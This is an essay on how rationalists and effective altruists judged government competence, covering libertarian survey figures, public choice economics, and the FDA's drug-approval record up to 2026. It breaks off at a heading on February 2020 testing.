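# Rationalist and effective-altruist judgments of government competence, from the FDA to COVID-19 and AI

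## Who distrusted government, and the economics behind the distrust

Rationalists here are the people around the web forum LessWrong and blogs such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex (since 2021 Astral Codex Ten), who share an interest in clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Effective altruists, or EAs, use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and have built charities, research groups and grant-makers to do it. Well before 2020, many writers in these two overlapping communities thought that governments performed badly and regulators worst of all.

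COVID-19 turned that opinion into an argument about AI. The argument is that governments bungled the pandemic even though experts had warned of one for decades and understood the threat fairly well, so they will also bungle advanced AI, which is stranger and may arrive faster. People who want AI to go well should therefore put their effort into technical work on safe systems and expect little from policy. The economist Scott Sumner made the first half of this argument early, on 2 March 2020, at Econlib (2020), an economics website. He wrote that the United States had barely a tenth of the surgical masks it needed and was rolling out tests much more slowly than South Korea. He concluded that governments are too big and cumbersome to protect anyone in a crisis, including an accidental nuclear war, an asteroid strike or "AI run amok". A reader drew the opposite lesson the same evening, that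 if South Korea could respond quickly, government as such was capable of it.

Governments' failures in pandemics are evidence that they will mishandle AI only if those failures had general causes that apply to other threats too. Economists have a well-developed theory of such causes, and the rationalists knew that theory. But a simpler explanation of their distrust would be that they were already libertarians.

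### How libertarian were they?

Some rationalists were libertarians. The first LessWrong survey, written up in 2009 as *Survey Results*, drew 166 people, of whom 138 gave a usable answer about politics. Sixty-two of them (45%) called themselves libertarians, compared with 53 liberals, 17 socialists and 6 conservatives. Goodman (2013), in *Libertarians, Liberals and Conservatives, Oh My!*, put libertarians at 7% of the American public. The libertarian share on LessWrong fell as the forum grew. By *2012 Survey Results*, liberals had overtaken libertarians, and socialists were close behind at 27.5%. Libertarians were again the largest group in *2022 Survey Results*, though only 186 people took part.

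| Year of LessWrong survey | People taking part | Libertarian | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38.4% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% |
| 2024 | 279 | 27.5% | 36.4% |

The respondents are volunteers who answered a long questionnaire on a website, so small changes in the share mean little. Even so, it was a quarter or more in each of these years, several times the American figure, though never a majority.

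Readers of Alexander's blog were a larger group with more ordinary politics. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports about 5,500 responses. On a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10, the mean was 4.55, a little left of the midpoint of 5.5; 58.9% of respondents were clearly left of centre and 31.9% right of it. Alexander also paid a hundred online workers in the United States and Britain to take nearly the same survey, and their mean was almost identical, at 4.5. The two groups differed by more than a point on only one political issue, the minimum wage, which almost all the online workers wanted to raise, while his readers were split. The control group was small, but the result suggests that his readers had ordinary politics and an economist's doubts about a popular regulation.

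Effective altruists leaned further left. Of the 2,078 respondents to a 2024 community survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024), 26% of American adults placed themselves left of centre, though the comparison is rough because many EAs are not American. Libertarians were about as rare among EAs as in Goodman's figures for the American public, so any over-representation was among the rationalists.

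Political identity explains some of the distrust but leaves much of it unexplained. A social democrat who reads LessWrong and thinks badly of drug regulators probably got that opinion from economics, since it doesn't come from social democracy.

### Five ways for a government to go wrong

Public choice economics explains what governments do by the incentives of voters, politicians, officials and lobbies. Its founders, including James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, assumed that people do not become more selfless when they enter public office. Several mechanisms follow, and each can hold without the others.

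Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how a wasteful rule can survive when its benefits are concentrated and its costs are dispersed. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and brings ten firms $10 million each, for a net loss of $200 million a year. If a firm spends $1 million on lobbyists and they raise the rule's chances by 50 percentage points, the firm gains an expected $5 million. A citizen who values his time at $20 an hour and takes a quarter of an hour to write to a legislator uses $5 of time to save $3, even if the letter works. The 100 million people will also struggle to organise, because each would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not he joined it. The ten firms can organise more easily because they can see which of them isn't contributing. The usual example is the American sugar programme, which keeps prices up for a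 few thousand growers at the expense of everyone who eats sugar.

The losers may not know the rule exists. Anthony Downs had explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose the better candidate would leave a voter $1,000 better off, and the chance that one vote decides the election is one in ten million. Casting an informed vote is then worth a hundredth of a cent to that voter, far less than the value of the evening it would take to study the candidates' programmes. Each voter therefore has good reason to stay ignorant, even if the result is bad for all of them.

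In 1971, George Stigler extended this analysis to regulators. A regulator depends on the industry for information, often recruits from it, and hears from firms every week but rarely from their customers. Over time it may come to serve the firms, which economists call regulatory capture. Stigler went further, claiming that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, when a licensing board made up of working hairdressers lengthens the training it requires, it protects hairdressers from new competitors much more than it protects customers from bad haircuts.

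Even an honest and independent official faces lopsided penalties. Consider the position of an inspector who is unsure whether a bridge is sound. If she opens it and it falls, there are identifiable victims, an inquiry, and the end of her career. If she closes a sound bridge for a year, thousands of drivers lose an hour a day but nobody connects the delay with her, so she will close too many bridges. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, mainly accuse it of this kind of excessive caution. A commenter on Sumner's Econlib post argued that the best number of snake-oil salesmen is probably above zero, because a filter strict enough to stop all of them also stops or delays some drugs that work.

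In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan disagreed with Downs, arguing that voters' mistakes lean one way. If voters were merely ignorant, their mistakes would be random and tend to cancel, so a well-informed tenth of the electorate could decide the outcome. In Caplan's account, voters systematically underrate trade with foreigners, for instance, and keep such beliefs because they are pleasant and do the believer no harm. A shopper who refuses foreign goods pays higher prices, whereas a voter loses almost nothing by casting one vote for a tariff.

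Caplan's account conflicts with Olson's, in which bad rules survive because the majority isn't paying attention, and publicity would help. Caplan argues that the majority gets what it asks for, so a more responsive government would do worse. People who cite "public choice" as a reason to expect government failure seldom say which account they mean, though the two imply nearly opposite remedies.

### From George Mason to LessWrong

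Economics blogs linked these ideas to the rationalists. Buchanan's research centre moved to George Mason University, in Virginia, in the early 1980s, and four economists there later became some of the most widely read bloggers in their field. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok have run Marginal Revolution since 2003, and Caplan wrote for years at Econlib. Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and one of his main co-authors was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whose posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong.

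*Survey Results* estimates that the average LessWrong member in 2009 had read about half of Overcoming Bias. Yet most respondents with a view on how AI would develop disagreed with Hanson. He expected AI to transform the economy broadly and gradually, while Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself very fast, and 85 of the 114 sided with Yudkowsky. Someone who thinks that institutions react slowly, and also that the decisive period may be short, has two reasons to look for a solution that does not depend on institutions.

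Sumner, in turn, praised an imaginary dialogue by Yudkowsky as prophetic (Econlib, 2017). In it, a central banker trusts his own experts' forecast of 2% inflation over the lower forecast implied by bond prices.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the fullest rationalist treatment of institutional failure, also opens with central banking. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, asks whether an amateur can ever be confident that an elite institution is making a serious mistake. A modest amateur would look for reasons the Bank of Japan might know better, such as the country's ageing population or enormous debt. Yudkowsky rejected that modesty and believed some economics bloggers who had said the bank was keeping money far too tight. He held that the policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars in growth until a new government changed it.

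Yudkowsky then considered when such confidence is justified. In the chapter "Moloch's Toolbox" he sorted the causes of failure into three kinds. First, decision-makers may gain nothing, or even lose, by doing what would help others, as with the bridge inspector. Second, they may have no reliable way to learn what they need to know, even though somebody else knows it. Third, everyone can be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, although all would be better off if they changed together. He used venture capital as a simple model of elections. An investor avoids a start-up she likes if she thinks later investors will refuse to fund it, and a voter avoids a candidate he likes because he expects others to think the candidate cannot win.

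Most of this applies to universities, hospitals and markets as much as to ministries. It is a theory of why civilisation leaves obvious improvements undone, and gives no general reason to trust private actors over public ones. A later chapter concedes that few people discover a broken system by such analysis. They learn, for example, from economists who blog about American health care, and from friends who have been through it, that the system is a mess.

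The LessWrong post *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* later argued that Yudkowsky had got the Bank of Japan case wrong, and that the mistake undermines a key point of the book because the case was his leading example of an outsider beating the experts. Readers disagreed about how much of the book's argument the error affects. The three kinds of failure do not depend on Japanese growth figures, but the claim that a well-read amateur can spot such failures from outside needs successful examples, and the book had only two major ones.

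Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) took up the same subject through Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Alexander used the poem's devouring god, Moloch, as a name for situations in which competition makes everybody worse off. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every owner runs one, every farm clears $700. An owner who then switches his filter off makes $999 while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive to do this, so the lake ends up polluted again.

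Alexander had first used the fish farm example in an essay against libertarianism, to argue that someone should have the power to fine polluters. The coordination problems that explain why governments fail are also the standard reason for having governments. Rationalists who took only a low opinion of institutions from Moloch missed this argument for them.

### What the theory explains badly

In the late 1970s the United States began dismantling several of the regulatory regimes that public choice economists often cited. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set air fares. Most airlines opposed the change at first. The trucking companies and the truck drivers' union, both highly concentrated and well organised, also opposed it, but they lost to the millions of scattered people who buy plane tickets and freight.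 The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), credited economists' arguments, politicians looking for a popular cause, and regulators who had changed their minds. Sam Peltzman, an economist of Stigler's school, replied in 1989 that regulation tends to collapse once it stops being profitable for the industry. That explanation fits the airlines fairly well, but he admitted that trucking was harder to explain because the truckers still had a great deal to lose.

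Public choice theory predicts little if it can be stretched to explain both a rule and its repeal. It works best for obscure rules that harm each person only slightly, because the people harmed are not paying attention. But a pandemic is in the news for months, government failure harms everyone, and politicians know that voters will remember. Olson's and Downs's mechanisms should weaken under those conditions, while the inspector's fear of visible error remains or grows. Anyone who expected governments to fail in 2020 on public choice grounds was relying mostly on this last mechanism.

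The assumption that people act out of self-interest does not fit some of the evidence. Downs's calculation implies that hardly anyone should vote, yet more than 150 million Americans did in 2020. Voters' opinions on policy are also surprisingly weakly related to their personal finances. Caplan himself accepts this, and thinks most voters sincerely want what is best for the country but are wrong about what that is. Officials often take lower pay for work they believe in. Sumner did not blame selfishness either. He complained at Econlib that in the recession of 2008–09 the Federal Reserve turned out to have no plan for when interest rates reached zero. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, had discussed suitable remedies as an academic but could not persuade his colleagues, a problem of committee decision-making that had little to do with incentives.

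The incentives that public choice theory describes exist in every democracy, including South Korea, so they cannot by themselves explain why one government had large numbers of tests while another did not.

### Cowen's revision

The concept of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, fills this gap. Cowen, one of the George Mason economists, promoted it to his fellow libertarians just before the pandemic. In Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), published on New Year's Day, he wrote that the old libertarian movement was "pretty much hollowed out". He thought its smarter members had drifted towards a position he named State Capacity Libertarianism, which he defined in eleven propositions.

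Cowen still put markets first on his list, but he distinguished a state's strength from its size. Denmark's government should be smaller, he wrote, yet the country is still one of the freer and more secure places in the world. He attributed many American failures to too much regulation, and many others, such as those on climate change, schools, traffic congestion and decaying infrastructure, to a government that cannot do its job. East Asia's rise required both markets and more capable states, though he thought less government would have done as well or better. He warned that state capacity can be very dangerous when it grows quickly, as it did in Germany and Japan. He also urged readers to "just admit" that public health, one of the major successes of the age, had relied heavily on state capacity.

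This changes the position on government competence. Under the older view, failure is typical of government agencies, and the remedy is to take work away from them. Cowen's view is that a failing agency may be too weak or badly run, and that the remedy may be to build it up.

Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, recognised the shift in his own thinking and in the growing intellectual influence of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live. Other libertarians were less enthusiastic. A reply at Econlib fairly complained that Cowen had listed assertions without arguing for them. *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II*, at the Volokh Conspiracy, gave a qualified "no" on whether libertarians should follow Cowen. Kling, in *Should libertarians heart state capacity?*, called Cowen's post interesting but restated the old worry that officials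 who spend other people's money on someone else's needs will buy the wrong things at the wrong price because they have no personal stake in the result.

The Mises Institute, which favors a stricter libertarianism than Cowen's, used public choice theory to argue against him. It replied that skilful technocratic management has no constituency, and that public choice economists especially should know this. That may well be right about American politics, but it does not explain how Denmark and much of East Asia developed capable states.

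## Slow drug approvals and unseen deaths at the FDA before 2020

Before the pandemic, the FDA's slow drug approvals were the rationalists' standard example of harm caused by an agency's caution. Economists and pharmacologists have counted drugs, delays and deaths since the early 1970s, so there is better evidence on this complaint than on most others about government.

### What the law requires

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has approved it. The economist Marc Law, in his *History of Food and Drug Regulation in the United States* (2004), traces that rule to 1937, when a Tennessee firm sold a drug dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies show that a drug was safe before they sold it. A company could then sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

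The sedative thalidomide led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the safety data were too thin. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), the manufacturer had meanwhile given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 deformed babies were born in the United States. Both houses passed the amendments unanimously.

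Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected. The agency also had to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked.

Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage, and European researchers discovered the link to birth defects. Two drug researchers quoted in an article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, believed that the 1962 rules would still have let thalidomide onto the American market. Ending automatic approval was a more fitting response, since Kelsey had been able to hold the drug back only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete.

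### Two errors and one punishment

A regulator can approve a bad drug (a Type I error) or delay a good one (a Type II error). Alex Tabarrok, one of the George Mason bloggers, argued in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that only the first is dangerous to the FDA, because newspapers can name the people a bad drug kills but nobody counts those who die waiting for a good one. He wrote that the bodies of these uncounted dead lie in an "invisible graveyard".

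In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), the pharmacologist William Wardell described what happened after the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol for angina in 1974. He estimated that the approval came at least six years late. Although it rested on 13 published controlled studies, a House subcommittee called hearings, heard a consultant attack all 13, and accused the FDA of breaking the law. Readers of Astral Codex Ten gave the opposite example of John Nestor, an FDA reviewer who approved no new drugs between 1968 and 1972. The agency moved him to a job with nothing to do, but reinstated him with an apology after he protested.

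Officials can also face pressure to approve drugs faster. In 1970 the FDA released L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, unusually early, and Wardell reports that congressmen who had the disease had pressed for it. Two decades later, AIDS patients won faster approvals. Law cites research showing that whether a disease has an organised interest group affects approval times. So officials' incentives depend partly on whether the people waiting for a drug can make themselves seen, which is Olson's point about organised minorities.

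A simple calculation shows how many deaths the imbalance can cause. Suppose a new drug saves 5,000 lives a year, but with probability p it instead kills 10,000 people before anyone withdraws it. One more year of testing would show which is true. Approving the drug now would save an expected 5,000 × (1 − p) lives during that year and kill an expected 10,000 × p people. Waiting therefore saves lives on balance only if 10,000p is greater than 5,000(1 − p), which means that p must exceed one third. If p is 10%, waiting leads to 3,500 more expected deaths than approving the drug now.

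If the official is blamed for every death the drug causes but for only one in ten of the deaths from waiting, she will order the extra year whenever 10,000p is greater than 500(1 − p), which means whenever p exceeds about 5%. When p is between 5% and 33%, she protects herself from blame by ordering a delay that increases the expected number of deaths.

The one-third threshold depends on how soon somebody notices that the drug is killing people. If a bad drug would kill 50,000 people before its withdrawal, the delay is worth it whenever the probability that the drug is bad is above 9%.

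### Counting the missing drugs

In a 1973 paper, Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure the harm done by the 1962 amendments. He built a statistical model that tracked the yearly number of new drugs before 1962, then used it to estimate how many would have appeared afterwards under the old law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) reports that his estimate was 41 a year. The actual average for 1963–70 was 16.

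If the 25 missing drugs a year were mostly useless, the amendments had worked as intended. Peltzman therefore compared the money patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs with the value of the effective drugs they never got. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, he concluded that consumers had lost on net, by about as much as if every prescription had been taxed at 5–10%.

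The economist Peter Temin objected in 1980 that much of the decline came before the amendments. Peltzman's four-year averages were 39, 42 and 44 new drugs a year up to 1962, then 17 and 15. They show no earlier decline, but they would hide one that began in 1960 or 1961. A more serious problem is that the model assumes nothing else changed. Thalidomide may have frightened companies and doctors even if Congress had done nothing, and the FDA suggested that scientists had run short of new ideas.

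Comparing the United States with Britain helps test both explanations, because British companies had access to the same science and British doctors had prescribed thalidomide. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available exclusively in Britain as were available exclusively in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different dates, about twice as many reached Britain first. People came to use the term "drug lag" for the delay between when a useful drug could reach patients and when the regulator allows it.

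The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973. It was also slow to approve drugs that American companies had invented, such as the antibiotic cephalexin, which 38 other countries approved first.

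More drugs need not mean better health, so Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, also examined whether the British had benefited. They had suffered more poisoning from new drugs, as expected, but this was a tiny part of all the harm from medicines, and the older drugs they would otherwise have taken had side effects too. Wardell judged that Britain had benefited overall, partly because it monitored drugs more closely after they went on sale, a form of regulation that the United States did less well.

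Estimates of deaths are much less reliable than counts of drugs. Wardell thought that practolol, a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart), would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. But by then Britain had restricted practolol because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. Econlib repeats another of his estimates, that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA cleared the sleeping pill nitrazepam in 1971, five years after Britain did. Wardell listed nitrazepam as still unavailable in the United States in 1979, so at least one detail of this widely repeated example is wrong.

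He also complained that in 1969 a single FDA reviewer had stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks. A few years later the government funded a similar trial, which found no fall in deaths when it reported in 1980. Only later, larger trials established the benefit. Critics who count the deaths from a delay are usually relying on results that the reviewers did not have at the time.

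The lag continued into the 1980s. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977–87, put it at an average of 1.9 years, with no improvement between the first and second halves of that period. British patients got respiratory drugs 5.1 years sooner than Americans and cancer drugs 2.9 years sooner. But the difference in which drugs the two countries had was considerably smaller than before, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

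### How much proof each disease deserves

All this suggests the FDA was too slow on average, but an average is a poor guide to a particular drug. A dying patient with no other treatment should accept risks that someone with mild anaemia should refuse. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) turned that intuition into a calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a revised version under the same title.

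By convention, a drug trial sets its pass mark so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A lower pass mark lets through more useless drugs and rejects fewer good ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the mark that does the least total harm for each disease, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. They assumed that a drug has a 50% chance of working and otherwise causes only side effects, to which they assigned a harm of 0.07 per patient. They equated the harm of rejecting a good drug with the severity of the disease:

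severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

For N patients, the expected harm is then

½ × N × (0.07 × chance of approving a useless drug + severity × chance of rejecting a good one),

plus the harm done during the trial, to volunteers who take a bad drug and to everyone who waits for a good one. The calculation picks the pass mark and the number of volunteers together.

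Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times the harm of the side effects. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each group and lets through 27.9% of useless drugs, but it rejects only 1.2% of good ones. Under the usual standard, which lets through 2.5% of useless drugs, a trial of the same size would reject about 19% of good drugs, and the expected harm from wrong decisions would be nearly five times as great. For prostate cancer, which has a severity of 0.05, the best standard is twice as strict as the usual one.

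| Disease | Severity | Least harmful chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

The later version by Isakov and colleagues gives similar ranges, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

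Critics of the FDA welcomed these results, which support them only in part. The usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version, but the five for which it was too lax include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, and account for about three quarters of all the cases. The sample also includes only leading causes of death, so it leaves out the milder conditions where strictness makes most sense. Scott Alexander had cited the study as showing that the FDA was far too conservative, with a few small exceptions. He accepted a correction at Astral Codex Ten after a reader pointed out the problem with the sample.

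The 50% figure is also open to doubt. If companies knew that more than a quarter of useless cancer drugs would pass, they would have reason to submit weaker drugs, and the right standard would be stricter than the model's.

### The fish-oil story

Alexander, a psychiatrist, was angry when he wrote his best-known attack on the agency. In *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2021, he described the FDA's delays over COVID-19 tests and vaccines, then argued that it behaves just as badly over diseases too rare to make the news.

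Alexander's example was babies with short bowel syndrome, who cannot digest enough food and live on nutrients fed into a vein. The FDA-approved fluid damaged their livers. European research suggested that a version with fish oil would do less damage, but the FDA had not approved it, and doctors who used it risked their licences. In Alexander's telling, Boston Children's Hospital found a loophole around 2010 that let it add fish oil on site, and the FDA tolerated this as long as none of the fluid crossed a state line. From about 2015 a doctor could apply to import the European product, but only after the baby's liver damage had begun. The FDA approved a fish-oil fluid in 2018, after what Alexander called twenty years of preventable damage and death.

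Alexander had got several of these facts wrong. After the blogger Kevin Drum and others challenged the story, he put the paragraph in italics, attached a warning, and added an entry to his public list of mistakes, but he still defended some of the disputed details. He explained that he had written while angry and had included things he half remembered without checking them. One reader wanted a full retraction because Alexander had presented the story as typical of a thousand others. Even if every detail had been right, a single case could not have shown that it was typical. The comparisons with Britain are much better evidence, but they support a more modest claim than Alexander's claim that everything the FDA does is like this.

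Alexander blamed hardly anyone at the FDA. He thought its mandate was bad because it punishes only one of the two errors, but that very able officials carried it out about as well as anybody could. He excused the politicians too, comparing them to leaders who dare not relax any measure against terrorism because voters would never forgive them for the next attack. A reader replied that he was then objecting to the law rather than to the FDA, and Alexander partly agreed. If the fault lies in the mandate, the same officials might do well under a different one, so the record of drug approval is weaker evidence of how competent they are than the angrier parts of his essay imply.

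Alexander also considered a moral defence of caution by analogy with courts, which let guilty people go free to avoid jailing innocent ones, as most of us think they should. He answered that courts are cautious about using force against people, whereas an FDA ban is itself a use of force against patients and doctors who both want to try a treatment. This is a good reply when the patient understands the risk, but a weaker one when the risk is still unknown and trials are needed to measure it.

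### Faster reviews, and Vioxx

In 1978 the FDA took an average of 34 months to decide on an application, although the law allowed it six. Wardell thought 100 more skilled reviewers, for $5 million, would do more good than the 600 research inspectors the government had just authorised. Congress eventually did something similar with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay a fee with each application and the FDA spends the money on reviewers.

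By the 2000s the FDA reviewed new drugs faster than its European counterpart. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Almost two thirds of the drugs that both agencies approved reached the United States first. Anyone who still cited the drug lag of the 1970s in 2020 was describing a problem that Congress had largely fixed by paying for a larger agency. That fix supports Cowen's view that some failures come from weak government.

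However, the review is only the last stage. In Wardell's figures for 1976, clinical testing took six years and the review another two and a half. Alexander puts the cost of getting a drug through the whole process at a billion dollars. He thinks the worst losses are drugs that nobody develops because of that cost, and comparisons of review times cannot measure those losses.

Law cites 2002 work by Mary Olson that linked the faster approvals to more adverse reactions from new drugs.

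The strongest economic argument for a strict regulator is that patients and their doctors often cannot tell whether a drug helped, even when the patient recovers. Sellers of useless drugs can then drive out sellers of good ones, as happened with patent medicines in the nineteenth century. A regulator whom doctors trust solves this problem. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that the FDA's power rests on its reputation for protecting patients. Officials who guard that reputation may be protecting the trust that makes every approved drug more useful.

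Carpenter's theory also offers an explanation for why large companies get their drugs approved faster than small ones. He showed that an agency concerned only with its reputation for safety could produce this pattern, which a follower of Stigler would suspect was the result of regulatory capture.

Vioxx is the best evidence that approving a bad drug can be as deadly as critics say delays are. The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Merck kept selling it until September 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

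Most people who took Vioxx had other painkillers to choose from, so the calculation by Isakov and colleagues would imply a strict standard. The case also bears on Wardell's 1979 proposal that the FDA approve most drugs after mid-stage trials and replace the large final trials with close monitoring of patients once the drug was on sale. L-dopa had reached the market that way and done well. But Vioxx was withdrawn four years after the first clear warning, and the argument for early approval in the worked example above depended on noticing harm quickly.

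### Aducanumab and unbundled approval

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, against the strong advice of its own expert committee. This was a mistake that the theory of an over-cautious regulator does not predict. Biogen had stopped the trials early because the drug seemed to be failing, then found a favourable result by reanalysing the data. The drug did clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the FDA accepted this as a sign that it would probably help patients. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

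Alexander first wrote that aducanumab might or might not work, and strengthened his language after readers who knew the field objected. One of them defended the approval, arguing that the drug was fairly safe and might help some patients. Others answered that about ten earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed, including some that removed amyloid. Lecanemab, a later drug of the same kind, slowed patients' decline slightly in a large trial. The theory behind aducanumab was therefore not hopeless, but the evidence for the drug itself was still very poor.

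An agency can be too strict with some drugs and too lax with others. Alexander compared the FDA to a police force that ignores a stalker but sends an armed squad after a marijuana grower. If he could only make the FDA stricter or looser, he would make it much looser, but he thought there was a better option, which he called unbundling.

FDA approval makes it legal for doctors to prescribe a drug, and in practice it also forces others to pay for it. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, covers most approved drugs, and Alexander suspected that private insurers follow because they fear lawsuits. One blogger calculated that if 30% of America's six million Alzheimer's patients took aducanumab, the drug would cost more than $100 billion a year. The FDA is not allowed to consider price. Alexander proposed that it should be able to legalize a drug without requiring insurers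 to cover it, so that desperate patients could buy unproven drugs with their own money.

He sketched a system that would rate drugs by stars. A two-star drug would be almost certainly safe but unproven, and only leading specialists could prescribe it. Ordinary doctors could prescribe a drug at three stars, companies could advertise it at four, and insurers would have to pay for it at five. He thought this would also protect the agency's reputation, since a two-star drug that failed would not discredit a five-star vaccine.

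Critics replied that companies often fail to carry out the confirmatory trials they promised after early approval. A company that can already sell its drug has less reason to run a trial that might end those sales. Alexander himself discussed an antidepressant that the company Axsome had made by combining two cheap, long-approved drugs in one pill. He observed that nobody would pay to find out whether the combination worked without the prospect of FDA approval and the high price that comes with it. His star ratings could preserve that incentive only if moving from three stars to five were worth a great deal of money.

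Something close to unbundling then happened to aducanumab, so American law evidently already allowed some room for approving a drug separately from paying for it. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. The drug remained legal, but few people bought it, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Nobody had to pay the $100 billion bill, as Alexander had predicted when he bet that somebody would step in.

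### New leaders and looser rules, 2025–26

Marty Makary, the first FDA commissioner of Trump's second term, shared some of the critics' aims. He was a surgeon known for attacking the official response to COVID-19, and he took office in March 2025. Pharmacy Times credits him with efforts to speed up approvals and clinical trials. In February 2026 AJMC, a journal on health-care management, reported that the FDA would require only one study for a new drug.

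That change addresses a complaint at least as old as Wardell's article. The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", and the FDA had long taken this to mean at least two successful trials. Wardell's example was a drug that cut deaths from a form of encephalitis from 70% to under 30% in a single study run at fourteen clinics. A second trial would have meant giving some patients a placebo, and letting many of them die, to confirm what doctors already knew. The FDA found a way around its own rule in that case. For a milder disease, a second trial is a useful guard against a lucky result, and the work of Isakov and colleagues would support keeping the requirement.

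While the FDA's rules loosened, virtually all of the senior career officials who applied them resigned, retired or were forced out within a year, Fortune (2026) reported. Politics also affected individual decisions. According to Scientific American's *Trump's FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigns*, Makary clashed with the president over flavoured vapes, which the FDA then approved, and stepped down over that decision in May 2026.

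The agency has had no permanent head since. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the post to stay unfilled for the rest of the president's term. The FDA also shelved a controversial voucher programme for drug companies the same month, according to RAPS's *This Week*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.

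The FDA is still approving new drugs. *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) reports 22 novel approvals in the third quarter of 2026, more than Peltzman's yearly average for the period after 1962, though the two counts define a new drug differently. But most of those drugs entered trials long before the upheaval. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that more than 1,000 posts were vacant and that companies were finding it harder to deal with the agency. Libertarian critics had asked for a less demanding FDA, and the user-fee law had shown what a better-staffed one could do. By late 2026 the FDA was demanding less evidence from companies but had too few people to review it.

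## American tests and vaccines in the pandemic, and the later verdicts

In the first two months of 2020 the United States had almost no working tests for COVID-19. In a 2021 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blamed the FDA, which he said had killed thousands by delaying tests and thousands more by delaying vaccines. Alex Tabarrok had made the same complaints on Marginal Revolution during the delays, as had Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player whose weekly COVID posts many rationalists relied on. Government auditors and medical researchers have since examined most of the decisions these writers criticized.

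### February 2020

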